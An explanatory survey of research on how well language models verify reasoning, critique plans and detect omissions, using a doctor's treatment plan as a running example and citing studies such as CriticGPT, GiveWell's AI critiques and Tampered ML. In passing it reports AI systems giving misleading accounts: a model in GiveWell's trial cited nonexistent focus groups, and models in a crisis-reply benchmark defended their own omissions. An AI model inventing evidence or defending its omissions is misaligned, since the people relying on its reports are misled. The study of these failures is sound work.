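For plans whose answers can't be checked, the closest comparison is grading Olympiad proofs without the official solution. Olympiad problems still have correct proofs, and experts largely agree on how many marks an error should lose. Reviewers of research plans often disagree about what counts as a correct plan and how serious a flaw is, so when a model's judgments poorly match one reviewer's, either the model or the reviewer could be wrong.

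## How a model reaches a verdict on someone else's reasoning

When nobody can look up whether a verdict is right, it helps to know how the model reached it. A model can work out its own answer and compare it with the supplied one, or it can test each step of the supplied reasoning. With the doctor's pneumonia draft, it can write its own treatment plan and compare it with hers, or it can check her draft line by line, including whether amoxicillin suits this patient and whether seven days is long enough.

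Comparing a supplied answer with the model's own works well when only one answer is right and the model can find it. Mistakes in the model's own answer lead it to reject correct solutions. On hard problems, Zhou and colleagues found such mistakes in 39.1% of the cases where a verifier had rejected a correct solution.

Comparison also misleads when several answers are good. For a patient who can't take penicillin, doxycycline and levofloxacin may both be reasonable, so a model that would have chosen one has no reason to object to the other. Research plans differ even more, since two scientists can test the same hypothesis with different experiments. And comparison misses bad reasoning behind a good conclusion. If a doctor chose the right drug because she misread a laboratory result, her answer will match the model's, but the same misreading may make her next decision wrong.

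Following the steps should avoid these problems, but it fails when the model judges a step by how plausible it sounds instead of whether it follows. In *C2-Faith* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini judged chains of reasoning that contained altered steps. The altered steps it wrongly accepted had unusually many procedural words, such as "let" and "substitute". Concrete mathematical objects, such as fractions and roots, were more common in the ones it caught. Plans consist largely of procedural language, so they may be hard to check for the same reason.

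Models also fill in missing steps. One solution to a logic problem in *LogicGraph* (2026) drew a conclusion from two facts without citing the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language models accepted it, apparently because they supplied the rule themselves. People do this too, and are usually right to. A doctor who writes "penicillin allergy, so doxycycline" doesn't need to spell out the connection, but filling in a missing step is dangerous when the author never thought of it.

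Neither route helps much if the model accepts a faulty question. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes a university-level algebra problem that asks for a proof of a false statement. Human graders gave the resulting "proofs" zero, while nearly every leading model gave them 0.9 or 1.0 out of 1. On another problem, models took marks off solutions that correctly showed part of the statement was false.

### Right answers with broken reasoning

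To find out whether models really check reasoning, a researcher needs solutions with right answers and wrong arguments. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues made 1,001 of them from school and competition mathematics problems. They spoiled sound solutions in four ways:

- They deleted a fact from the question, so that the solution relied on information nobody had given.
- They shuffled the steps.
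- They removed an essential step.
- They had a model rewrite the solution as a circular argument that asserts the answer without deriving it.

One of the circular solutions is to a problem about a boy who has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution gives 20 trucks as the answer, based on the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium".

Nine reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before answering, graded each solution from 0 to 3. Any grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw. The models also solved the original problems and graded two control sets, one of sound solutions and one of solutions with faulty reasoning and wrong answers. For comparison, 195 American adults did all four tasks on a smaller set of the easier problems.

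| Task | Accuracy of nine models | Accuracy of 195 people |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or higher | 80.8% |
| Grade a sound solution | 90.5% or higher | 83.1% |
| Grade faulty reasoning with a wrong answer | 97.4% or higher | 80.3% |
| Grade faulty reasoning with the right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

OpenAI's o1, the weakest at the last task, gave full marks to three-quarters of the flawed solutions. GPT-5 detected 51.6% of the flaws, and Claude Fable 5 detected the most, at 83.4%. On solutions with right answers, o1's balanced accuracy was roughly 60%, and Claude Fable 5's was at least 87%.

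The wrong-answer solutions might have been easy to spot because a model had written them in a recognisable style. So the researchers made 240 more that imitated the style of the original solutions. The five models they retested still caught 89% to nearly 100% of them.

Most models recognised circular arguments, many had trouble with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing. The people tested were also close to chance on solutions with missing steps, and a reader who can easily supply the missing step may reasonably consider the solution complete. The grading instructions warned against "logical leaps", but none of their worked examples left out a step. One example was a shuffled solution that received only 1 out of 3, so failures on shuffled steps are stronger evidence of a defect than failures on missing steps.

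Sun and colleagues call the difference between solving and grading a *production-evaluation gap*, and emphasise that it is much smaller in people. But its size depends on how well the person or model solves the problems. Claude Fable 5 has a gap of at least 11 percentage points, compared with 6 for people, but it scored higher than they did at both tasks, on a set that included harder problems. The human results are more useful as evidence that ordinary readers can see most of these flaws. People also spent less time grading than solving, while the models wrote more when grading the flawed solutions than when solving the problems.

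Pandit and colleagues found that models judged proof steps more accurately than they wrote them, which seems to contradict these results. But their study used Olympiad problems that the models often failed to solve, and it did not select errors that left the final answer unchanged.

### Does a right answer hide the flaw?

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *answer confirmation bias*, a tendency to excuse faulty reasoning when it leads to an answer the model believes is right. They first looked for this bias in the models' written reasoning, using Claude Haiku 5.5 to classify it by the approach the model took and how it handled the flaw.

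One problem describes a 60-mile bicycle trip with a stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The solution never subtracts the 15 miles but still concludes that the stops are 25 miles apart. DeepSeek R1 noticed the omission, assumed that the student had done the subtraction "internally", and gave full marks. Such excuses largely disappeared when the answer was wrong.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. When the researchers classified 100 cases by hand, they agreed with Claude Haiku 5.5 about which route the model had taken in 73 of them, while random labels in the same proportions would have agreed in about half. Their instructions also described independent solving as glossing over the student's steps, so the definition of that label already includes part of the failure it is meant to explain. In the bicycle example, DeepSeek R1 made excuses even though it was following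 the student's steps, so that route doesn't prevent excuses.

A model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that information about who wrote a response, or when, can shift a model's verdict without appearing in its explanation. Sun and colleagues had only summaries of the reasoning for several of the commercial models.

Researchers looked inside four models with publicly available weights using *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. In GPT-oss-20B, a probe trained on solutions that the model had graded correctly could tell sound reasoning from flawed with about 89% accuracy. On flawed solutions that the model had accepted, the probe did worse than chance. As the model wrote its evaluation of these solutions, the probability that the probe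 assigned to the reasoning being valid rose from about 50% to more than 80%.

Sun and colleagues interpret this as the right answer gradually overriding the model's representation of the bad reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of detecting validity, because the verdict was correct in every case used to train the probe. The rise would then show only that the model was forming its verdict.

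Another analysis suggests that models sometimes detect a flaw but accept the solution anyway. For GPT-oss-20B, a probe trained on all the cases detected 84% of shuffled solutions, while the model's verdicts caught 23%. When a fact was missing from the question, the probe did no better than the verdicts. But the result for shuffled solutions is hard to reconcile with the paper's other finding that a probe trained this way does little better than chance on the flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B accepted.

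To test whether the final answer causes the mistaken verdicts, the researchers recorded the activations produced by an answer that was one too high and substituted them while the model read the original solution. This turned 52% to 86% of the mistaken acceptances into rejections, depending on the model. Editing the answer in the text had a similar effect.

The experiment shows that the answer influences the verdict. It doesn't show that models examine the reasoning once the right answer is gone, because the substituted answer is wrong and a model can reject the solution for that alone. In one case, GPT-oss-20B rejected a circular solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21. In another, it still accepted a circular argument after the answer was changed from the correct nine hours of fundraising to ten. Deleting the answer would more directly test whether models examine the reasoning.

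All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a right answer is easy to recognise. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a related bias in a software task. A model checked a database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but after reading a false note from a supposed expert, it still judged the migration a failure. Here an opinion made the model too harsh, whereas in the mathematics tasks a right answer made it too lenient. Research and treatment plans often come with somebody's opinion but rarely with a known right answer.

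### Are better generators better evaluators?

Someone choosing a model to review plans might reasonably pick the one that writes the best plans. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) supports this choice. The researchers had 15 models respond to user requests, and GPT-4o compared each response with one from a baseline model. Each of the 15 models then judged such pairs, and the researchers measured how often its verdicts matched GPT-4o's.

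Models that wrote better responses were also better judges. The rank correlation between the two abilities, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, was 0.971 on a set of mostly technical requests and 0.839 on a more open-ended set. These figures exclude at least half of the comparisons, because GPT-4o changed its choice when the responses swapped places. Including them lowers the correlations to 0.793 and 0.743.

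GPT-4o set the standard for both tasks, so a model would do well at both just by resembling it. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when the researchers ranked 23 models by their skill as judges, the ranking also correlated at 0.86 to 0.89 with one based on human votes for the models' responses.

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that can answer a question is better at judging another model's answer to it. They had 11 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and writing and then judge weaker models' answers to the same questions.

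A simple correlation would be misleading here, because the judges called answers correct too often, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. If the weaker model is right, a lenient judge is usually right as well, whatever it knows. Those questions also tend to be easy ones that the judge can answer. The researchers therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the influence of whether the judged answer was correct. If G records whether the judge answered the question correctly, J whether its verdict was right, and A whether the answer it judged was correct, then

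partial correlation = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²)),

where r_GJ is the ordinary correlation between G and J, and likewise for the other pairs. Of the 33 results that Lin and colleagues report in detail, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. On 1,400 college-level multiple-choice questions, all 11 models were below 0.3.

Both findings can be true because one compares models and the other compares questions within a model. Suppose one model solves 90 of 100 problems and another solves 60. The first judges 90% of answers correctly and the second 60%, and each is equally accurate on the problems it solved and those it didn't. The better solver is then the better judge, but whether a model solved a particular problem doesn't help predict whether it judged an answer to that problem correctly.

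A hospital could therefore use writing ability as a rough guide when choosing between models, though neither study tested treatment plans. But the doctor shouldn't trust a model's verdict on her draft just because that model would have written a good plan for this patient.

Even on simple facts, a model's verdict can contradict the answer it generates, and making the two more consistent doesn't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that the small model Gemma-2-2B gave "fruit" as the most likely ending to "Olives are a kind of" but answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit. Across many pairs of things and categories, the model's confidence in producing a category correlated at 0.76 with its confidence in endorsing it. Training it to rank answers the same way in both tasks raised the correlation to 0.94, but a measure of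 how well its verdicts separated true pairs from false ones fell from 97.0 to 93.5.

### What changes when the model answers first

Having the model write its own answer before it judges is a simple way to connect generation and evaluation. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), this cut the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-4B accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%, even though the model could see the supplied answer throughout.

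This result is compatible with the evidence that solving a problem first makes models overlook bad reasoning, because the two findings concern different kinds of error. A model that has its own answer can easily spot a wrong one, but it can't judge the argument from the fact that the answers match. For example, having its own answer may help a model notice that the doctor prescribed the wrong drug, but it won't help much if she prescribed the right one for a bad reason.

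Using a model's own answer as a reference also makes its verdict depend on its own ability. When Lin and colleagues gave models their own answers this way, the partial correlation between how well they answered and how well they judged rose by about 0.35 on average. But on the college-level questions, the method beat ordinary judging only for models that answered more than about half correctly. A model may also object to a good alternative, so the doctor would do better to investigate a difference between her plan and the model's than to treat it as an error.

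### What training rewards

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that this teaches models to reach and confirm answers but not to examine arguments. They didn't test this explanation by training models differently, and they note that the better results of Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may mean that some developers have already found a remedy.

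Even models trained to score individual steps had trouble with flawed solutions that reached the right answer. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 94% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 68% of those with right answers. This may be due to how developers label the training data. To decide whether a step is good, they often have a model continue from that step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can correct a bad step as it continues, so the step gets a good label.

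*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how training a model to solve problems affects its ability to judge solutions, and vice versa. The researchers trained three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. They rewarded one version of each for solving problems, and another only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. The judging version trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so it couldn't succeed by approving everything. The researchers then tested the models on six sets of problems and had them judge a different model's solutions.

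| Model size | Problems solved after training to solve | Problems solved after training to verify | Correct verdicts before training | Correct verdicts after training to solve | Correct verdicts after training to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

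Models trained to verify solved about as many problems as models trained to solve, and they wrote shorter solutions. The largest used only about a quarter as much text. Training to solve barely improved verification in the smallest model and made it worse in the middle one.

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to verify improves solving, but that learning to solve doesn't improve verifying. The largest model fits this less well, since training it to solve improved its verdicts almost as much as training it to verify. If the trend continues, the asymmetry could disappear in much larger models, which they didn't test. For the smallest model, the results of training to solve were also not very hard to match. On one set of problems, where the researchers took a majority vote over many attempts, that training raised its score only from 52.2% to 54.2%.

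Verification training helps with solving, possibly because the model learns to judge solutions by working out the answer itself. If so, it would become a better solver but not necessarily better at spotting a bad argument for a right answer. The study doesn't settle this, because it labelled solutions right or wrong by their final answers.

A model can learn to recognise good solutions without learning to produce them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained the small model Pythia-1B to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. On new networks, it ranked the valid route above an invalid sequence in 99.3% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked to produce such routes, it never found one.

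This is possible because the researchers scored a route by how much training had increased the probability that the model would write it:

score = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training),

where β is a positive constant. Suppose the model originally had a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a particular valid route. Training that triples this chance gives the route a higher score than an invalid one whose probability hasn't changed, but the model will still almost never write it. Razin and colleagues proved that a model can separate right answers from wrong ones in this way even if its overall chance of producing a right answer grows by no more than a fixed factor.

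In principle, developers could train a model to recognise good research or treatment plans that it could not write. They would need many plans reliably labelled as sound or unsound, and labelling such plans is much harder than having a program check routes through a network.

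## What written critiques catch and what they miss

A model can recognise that a plan is bad and still be little help in fixing it. Suppose a doctor's draft plan for a pneumonia patient overlooks a penicillin allergy. If the model says only that the plan is unsound, she has to find the problem herself. The model could also reach that correct verdict for the wrong reason, such as objecting to the advice to rest. A useful critique would name the allergy, put it ahead of quibbles about wording, and not raise problems that don't exist.

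*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), which is about video captions, requires critiques to be accurate, complete and constructive, meaning that they also explain how to fix each error. For critiques of plans, the order of the points matters too, because a critique can meet all three requirements and still put the allergy nineteenth in a list of twenty.

### Sensing a flaw and naming it

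In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked whether models can describe the flaws they detect. They trained OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text, judge whether a summary was flawed, and write critiques. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game.

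To compare these skills on one scale, the researchers measured each by the quality of the summaries it led to. The model wrote two summaries of the same text. The generation score was the average quality of a single summary. For discrimination, the researchers kept whichever summary the model thought less likely to be flawed. For critiquing, the model criticised both, people judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the problem was, and the researchers kept the summary with the milder problem. Then

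discriminator-critique gap = (quality of the summary with the better verdict) − (quality of the summary with the milder critique).

Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap between how well models detected poor summaries and how well their critiques explained the flaws. This suggests that a model can detect a poor summary without being able to say why it is poor. The gap was about as large in big models as in small ones. It was also positive for a logic puzzle, but negative for addition and a reading test.

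They concluded that large models may detect flaws that they don't express. They also gave another explanation, that a model might recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries are often poor and mark the summary down without having found any flaw it could express.

Researchers can check a reasoning model's written reasoning for objections that its reply omits. In *RPCBench*, seven such models left out of their replies about 27% of the faulty premises they had identified in their reasoning. In *MMPCBench* (2026), which includes images as well as text, five models left out 46% of the flaws they had identified. These five models were about equally good at identifying flaws but differed much more in how many they reported. Both benchmarks test whether models object without being asked, so directly asking for criticism might bring out many of the omitted objections.

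Models also make the opposite mistake of stating a flaw and then ignoring it. *CausalT5k* (2026) tests models on questions about cause and effect that contain traps, such as a third factor that could explain both the supposed cause and its effect. Five models named the trap in 77–91% of cases, but in roughly half of all cases their final answer didn't take it into account. Llama 3.3 70B named 91.2% of the traps and acted on only 41.7%. A doctor who read only the conclusion of such a reply would miss the trap the model had named.

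### More objections, more false ones

Critics that find more real problems also tend to invent more problems. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one, so raters knew what a good critique should mention. The programmers also checked that an existing critic missed each bug at least some of the time.

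CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each task. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that the reviewers made fewer comments. Critiques with more claims were more likely to mention an inserted bug, but also more likely to include a trivial complaint or an imaginary bug. Models made both kinds of spurious comment much more often than people did.

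Suppose the plan has two real errors, the allergy and the missing advice about getting worse. The doctor gets one critique with three objections, of which only the allergy is real, and another with twenty, which include both errors. The short critique has a *precision* (the share of its objections that are real) of 33% and a *recall* (the share of real errors it finds) of 50%. The long one has a precision of 10% and a recall of 100%. The long one is better if she reads it all, since each objection takes a minute to check and a missed allergy could kill the patient. But if she stops after five objections, the short one may be better, because she might not reach the allergy in the long one.

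When human reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and edited or deleted them, they wrote more thorough critiques than they did alone, with fewer spurious points than CriticGPT's own. CriticGPT also criticised answers that a first rater had called flawless. In 24% of the cases where it raised a problem, a second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters marked down only 6% of such answers to a similar degree.

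### How to score a critique

Researchers can plant flaws in scientific papers as well as in code. For *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) weakened 500 papers on language processing, for example by removing a comparison with established methods or substituting an unsuitable dataset. They told each model which aspect of the paper to examine, such as the experimental design, and checked whether its top three objections included the planted flaw.

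GPT-4o named the right kind of limitation in 52% of cases, and human experts in 86%. Giving GPT-4o extracts from related papers raised its score to about 64%, so some of its failures came from not knowing what is standard in the field. This test is lenient, because "too few comparisons" counts even if the critique doesn't name the missing comparison. When objections were rated from 0 to 5 for specificity and relevance, GPT-4o averaged 1.34 and the experts 3.52. GPT-4o dates from 2024. The strongest models of 2026 can usually tell a tampered experiment design from the original, but choosing between two designs is easier than naming the flaw in one.

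When no flaw has been planted, researchers can compare a model's objections with those of real reviewers. Xu and colleagues did this for papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Of all the objections raised by GPT-4o or the reviewers, only about 16% were raised by both. But experts don't agree with one another much either. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found that an AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a human reviewer had made, about as many as a second human reviewer did (25.8%).

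Another way to evaluate written critiques is to have experts judge each criticism. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance, and if it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On a composite of the three ratings, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best human reviewer.

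The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. Most of their incorrect criticisms came from not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of material across long papers and supplements, or exaggerating minor issues.

The comparison probably favors the AI reviewers, because the researchers limited them to five criticisms per paper. They made 4.2 on average, while human reviewers made 8.8. If the composite is roughly the share of good criticisms, GPT-5.2 made about 2.5 good ones per paper, and a human reviewer who scored 48.2% on a review of average length would have made 4.2 good ones. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human had raised, so AI reviews are still a useful addition. A second AI review adds less, because AI reviewers overlapped with one another more than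 human reviewers did (21.0% versus 3.1% on the same measure).

A third kind of score measures whether the work improves when someone follows the critique. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses this approach because a critique can resemble an expert's without giving the writer anything to act on. In *CompassJudger-2* (2025), every model tested improved its answers after feedback from the paper's own critic, but feedback from a weaker critic often made the answers worse.

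However, improvement doesn't prove that the critique identified the flaw. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that good critiques could help even when they were written about a different answer to the same question, possibly because they contained useful information about the problem. Some of the improvement may also come from having a second try. Saunders and colleagues found that revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the best. Choosing the best of several revisions made without a critique seemed to work at least as well.

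For plans, somebody also has to judge whether the revised version is better. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an AI critic raised 21 to 26 points about an AI agent's research plans in each run, and the agent adopted most of them. The critic never changed which question the agent chose, but it always changed how the agent compared or measured things. In one run, the agent switched from judging its method by how smooth the output was to counting false alarms and missed events in later years. That looks like an improvement, but the adoption rate is weak evidence of quality because one model was accepting another model's advice.

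### GiveWell's experience

Between May and September 2025, GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to global health programmes, tried using AI to "red team" its own research, meaning to look for ways it could be wrong. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes the process. One model summarised the academic literature on a programme. Another read that summary and GiveWell's reports, generated 20 to 30 possible criticisms, checked whether the reports already covered them, and selected about 15. Staff then decided which ones deserved further work.

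| Programme | Critiques generated | Worth pursuing | Of those, new to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treating malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | at least 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |

In total, GiveWell staff kept 17 of at least 100 critiques, and 6 of the 17 were new to them. GiveWell had already identified the other 11 concerns but had left them out of the material it gave the model. Those 11 are good evidence of the model's ability, since it found them independently. Some of the ones about seasonal malaria medicine had taken a human team several weeks to find.

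One of the new critiques was about malnutrition programmes, which weigh children when they are admitted, usually when they are thinnest, and again when they leave. Some would have gained weight without treatment, so the comparison exaggerates its effect. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimates.

About 85% of the critiques misunderstood the research or seemed unlikely to change its conclusions. Even the good ones sometimes included invented evidence. One plausible critique was that free chlorine dispensers might discourage officials from investing in piped water, but the model cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that don't seem to have existed. Its estimates of effects on cost-effectiveness also had no sound basis. According to a GiveWell forum post, AI didn't help filter out the bad critiques, so staff had to do it.

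The whole process took about 75 minutes per programme, or seven and a half hours for all six, and produced an average of one new point worth pursuing per programme. A commenter on the forum asked whether researchers would have learned more by spending the time on the literature. GiveWell replied that it hadn't compared the two rigorously, but thought AI criticism was worthwhile for programmes it had studied less, such as syphilis treatment, and not for bed nets.

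The staff were judging criticism of their own organisation's work, so they may have dismissed some good objections. The models also dated from mid-2025. By December 2025, GiveWell guessed that about 30% of critiques were relevant, though it hadn't tested this systematically.

### Why omissions are harder to find

GiveWell's staff could discard a bad objection, but they couldn't see which good ones the model had failed to raise. The doctor has the same problem with her draft, which is missing the advice about getting worse. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why this kind of error is hard to catch. A reviewer can see a wrong item on the page and challenge it, but to find a missing item, the reviewer has to think of it, which the list's writer failed to do. Checking a plan for missing items is therefore a form of generation.

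Their argument uses sets. Let V be everything that could go on a list, S\* the items that belong on it, and Ŝ the items that a model actually writes. Suppose the doctor asks for a checklist of what her patient's treatment plan must cover, and that five items belong on it:

S\* = {an antibiotic that isn't a penicillin, a dose suited to his kidneys, the length of the course, a follow-up visit, what to do if he gets worse}

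The model writes four:

Ŝ = {an antibiotic that isn't a penicillin, the length of the course, a follow-up visit, a daily chest X-ray}

The X-ray is in Ŝ but not in S\*, so it is an error of commission. The dose and the advice about getting worse are in S\* but not in Ŝ, so they are errors of omission. Three of the model's four items are right, a precision of 75%, and it found three of the five that belong, a recall of 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

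F1 = 2 × (items in both sets) / (items in Ŝ + items in S\*) = 2 × 3 / (4 + 5) = 0.67.

A reviewer can catch the X-ray by asking whether it belongs on the list. But the four written items look the same whether or not the full list includes a kidney dose, so even a reviewer who judges every item perfectly can't tell from them whether the list is complete. A reviewer who knew there should be five items would know that something was missing, but not what.

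Chen and colleagues measured how much better models are at judging items than at listing them. They showed a model 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one task, the model judged each word separately. In the other, it listed all the words that fit. The gap is

Δ = (F1 when judging) − (F1 when listing).

The small model Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.60 when judging and 0.26 when listing, a gap of 0.34. A model 24 times larger scored 0.77 and 0.48, a gap of 0.29. The models were given all the candidate words, so they didn't have to recall anything. They also understood the rule, because the short programs they wrote to express it picked out the right words almost perfectly. Their difficulty was producing the whole set at once.

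To test reviewing, the researchers gave models lists of words with a particular meaning, after either adding two wrong words or removing two right ones. Qwen2.5-7B caught 71% of the added words but restored only 10% of the missing ones, and the 14-billion-parameter version caught 86% and restored 15%. The paper's headline result, that models detect wrong items six to seven times as often as missing ones, comes from these figures.

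The largest Qwen model restored 37.5% of the missing words, but it also suggested an average of 5.5 words for lists that were already complete. Some of these suggestions may have been good, because the dictionary that supplied the answers lacks some synonyms. The researchers therefore repeated the test with GPT-5.1 and the simple spelling rules, which leave no doubt about which words belong. GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the wrong words and restored 64% of the missing ones, but it also removed words from 64% of the correct lists and added words to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 could be due to chance. The subtraction may be too harsh, since any addition to a correct list seems to count as a false alarm, while a success requires naming the right word.

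Reviewing a list repeatedly will therefore tend to remove wrong items without adding missing ones. Having models write ten lists, combine them, and judge each item did not help either. The combined lists contained at most 55% of the items that belonged.

Most of these results come from small and medium-sized open models that had to answer without reasoning first. With reasoning switched on, the gap on the spelling rules fell from 0.26 to 0.01 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.08 to 0.04 for Claude Opus 4.8, because a model that can write notes can check the words one at a time. Reasoning also helped Claude Opus 4.8 considerably in writing tests that accept all correct programs, a task no simple rule can settle, but it didn't help GPT-5.1 there. No simple rule produces a complete treatment plan either, so reasoning may help less with plans than it did with spelling.

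### Listing first, then checking

Two studies of clinical documents test whether models can find omissions when someone first works out what the document should contain. The documents record past events, but the method could also work for plans.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied notes of the kind that AI "scribes" write from recordings of medical consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes that differ by one error. In 298 pairs, the faulty note omits a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it adds or alters something. Eight versions of an AI judge read the transcript and scored the notes. They gave the faulty note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

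When the judges saw one note at a time, none reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than perfect ones. Rewording the question, taking votes and automatically optimising the prompt changed how readily the judges objected, but didn't make them usefully better at telling the two kinds of note apart. This weakness may be specific to models. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors, probably because experienced doctors already know what to look for.

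Models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. The researchers built one system that did this in separate steps. An automatic prompt optimiser independently produced a single prompt with instructions to do much the same thing.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
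| One prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods still missed most of the omissions, especially when another part of the note repeated the missing fact. About a third of the improvement came from having a list of facts, and the rest from giving a separate verdict on each one. So the doctor would do better to ask about each checklist item in turn than to paste in the whole checklist and ask whether anything is missing.

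A model that writes the list also has to decide what is important enough to include. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, based that decision on doctors' past choices. They used 5,000 hospital admissions to train a small model to predict which sentences in a patient's records the doctors had covered in their summary of the stay. For a new patient, the system picks the 100 most important sentences, and a language model checks whether an AI-written summary covers each one.

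Two doctors reviewed the system's top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 patients, without knowing which method had produced them. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful, compared with 3.3 of the ten from a method in which a language model judged importance itself. The study doesn't show how many omissions both methods missed.

Models can usually tell whether something is missing when they are told what to look for. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 22 models on replies to people in crisis. When the models knew exactly what a reply should include, they failed to tell a reply that included it from one that didn't in only 4.1% of cases. They had more trouble fixing omissions. When a model had its own account of what was missing, its new reply met the requirement only 53.2% of the time. Models also often defended their omissions, most often when they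 had left out practical resources.

It is harder to list what a plan should contain than what a note or summary should contain. Everything that belongs in a consultation note came up in the consultation, so the list can be drawn from the transcript. A plan should also say what to do if the patient gets worse, but that requirement isn't in the patient's record. It has to come from a clinical guideline, earlier plans for similar patients, or the model's own knowledge. If the model writes the list, the check will miss anything the model leaves out. Earlier plans have a similar weakness. If the doctor's colleagues rarely wrote down what to do when a patient gets worse, a system trained on their plans would not flag that omission in hers.

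## Judging research plans

A checklist can help a scientist remember to include a control group, but not decide whether her experiment is a good idea. Suppose she plans to compare a new way of training language models with the standard method on a set of coding problems. A colleague could ask whether the comparison is fair, whether the new method will win, and whether a win would matter. These are separate questions, because the new method may lose a fair comparison, or win by too little for anyone to adopt it.

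Researchers have tested models separately on these judgements of soundness, success and worth. Nearly all the tests use research on AI, so the results may not carry over to biology or economics.

### Is the design sound?

The most complete test of soundness is *Tampered ML*, in which models choose between a published experiment and a copy with a planted flaw. Ebadian and colleagues built its 1,858 pairs from papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had selected for talks or special mention. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted facts about an experiment, such as its data, procedure and controls, from a paper and wrote them up as a proposal. It then planned a specific flaw and introduced it into a copy of the proposal.

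Further model calls checked whether the proposal in each pair matched the paper, whether the edit would change the actual experiment, whether a reader could detect the flaw without the paper, and whether the wording revealed which version was the copy. The most common flaw, in about a fifth of the pairs, was a confounded comparison, in which something else changes along with the factor under study.

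A practice item that the researchers wrote for human reviewers contains such a flaw. The experimenter chooses the method's settings, such as how fast the model learns, by trying them on the test set, the examples reserved for measuring final accuracy. The item also includes a phrase about following established best practices, which sounds rigorous but does not change the design.

Suppose the scientist tries 20 settings for her new method. All have a true accuracy of 80%, but luck moves each test score up or down by about two points. The best of the 20 will typically score about 84%. If she tries only one setting of the standard method, which is equally accurate, it will score about 80%, and her method will look about four points better. She can avoid this by choosing the settings on other examples and using the test set once.

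The best models picked the sound design in both presentation orders in 78–79% of pairs, and Opus 4.6 in only 43%. Since Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single presentations, it must often have changed its mind when the order changed:

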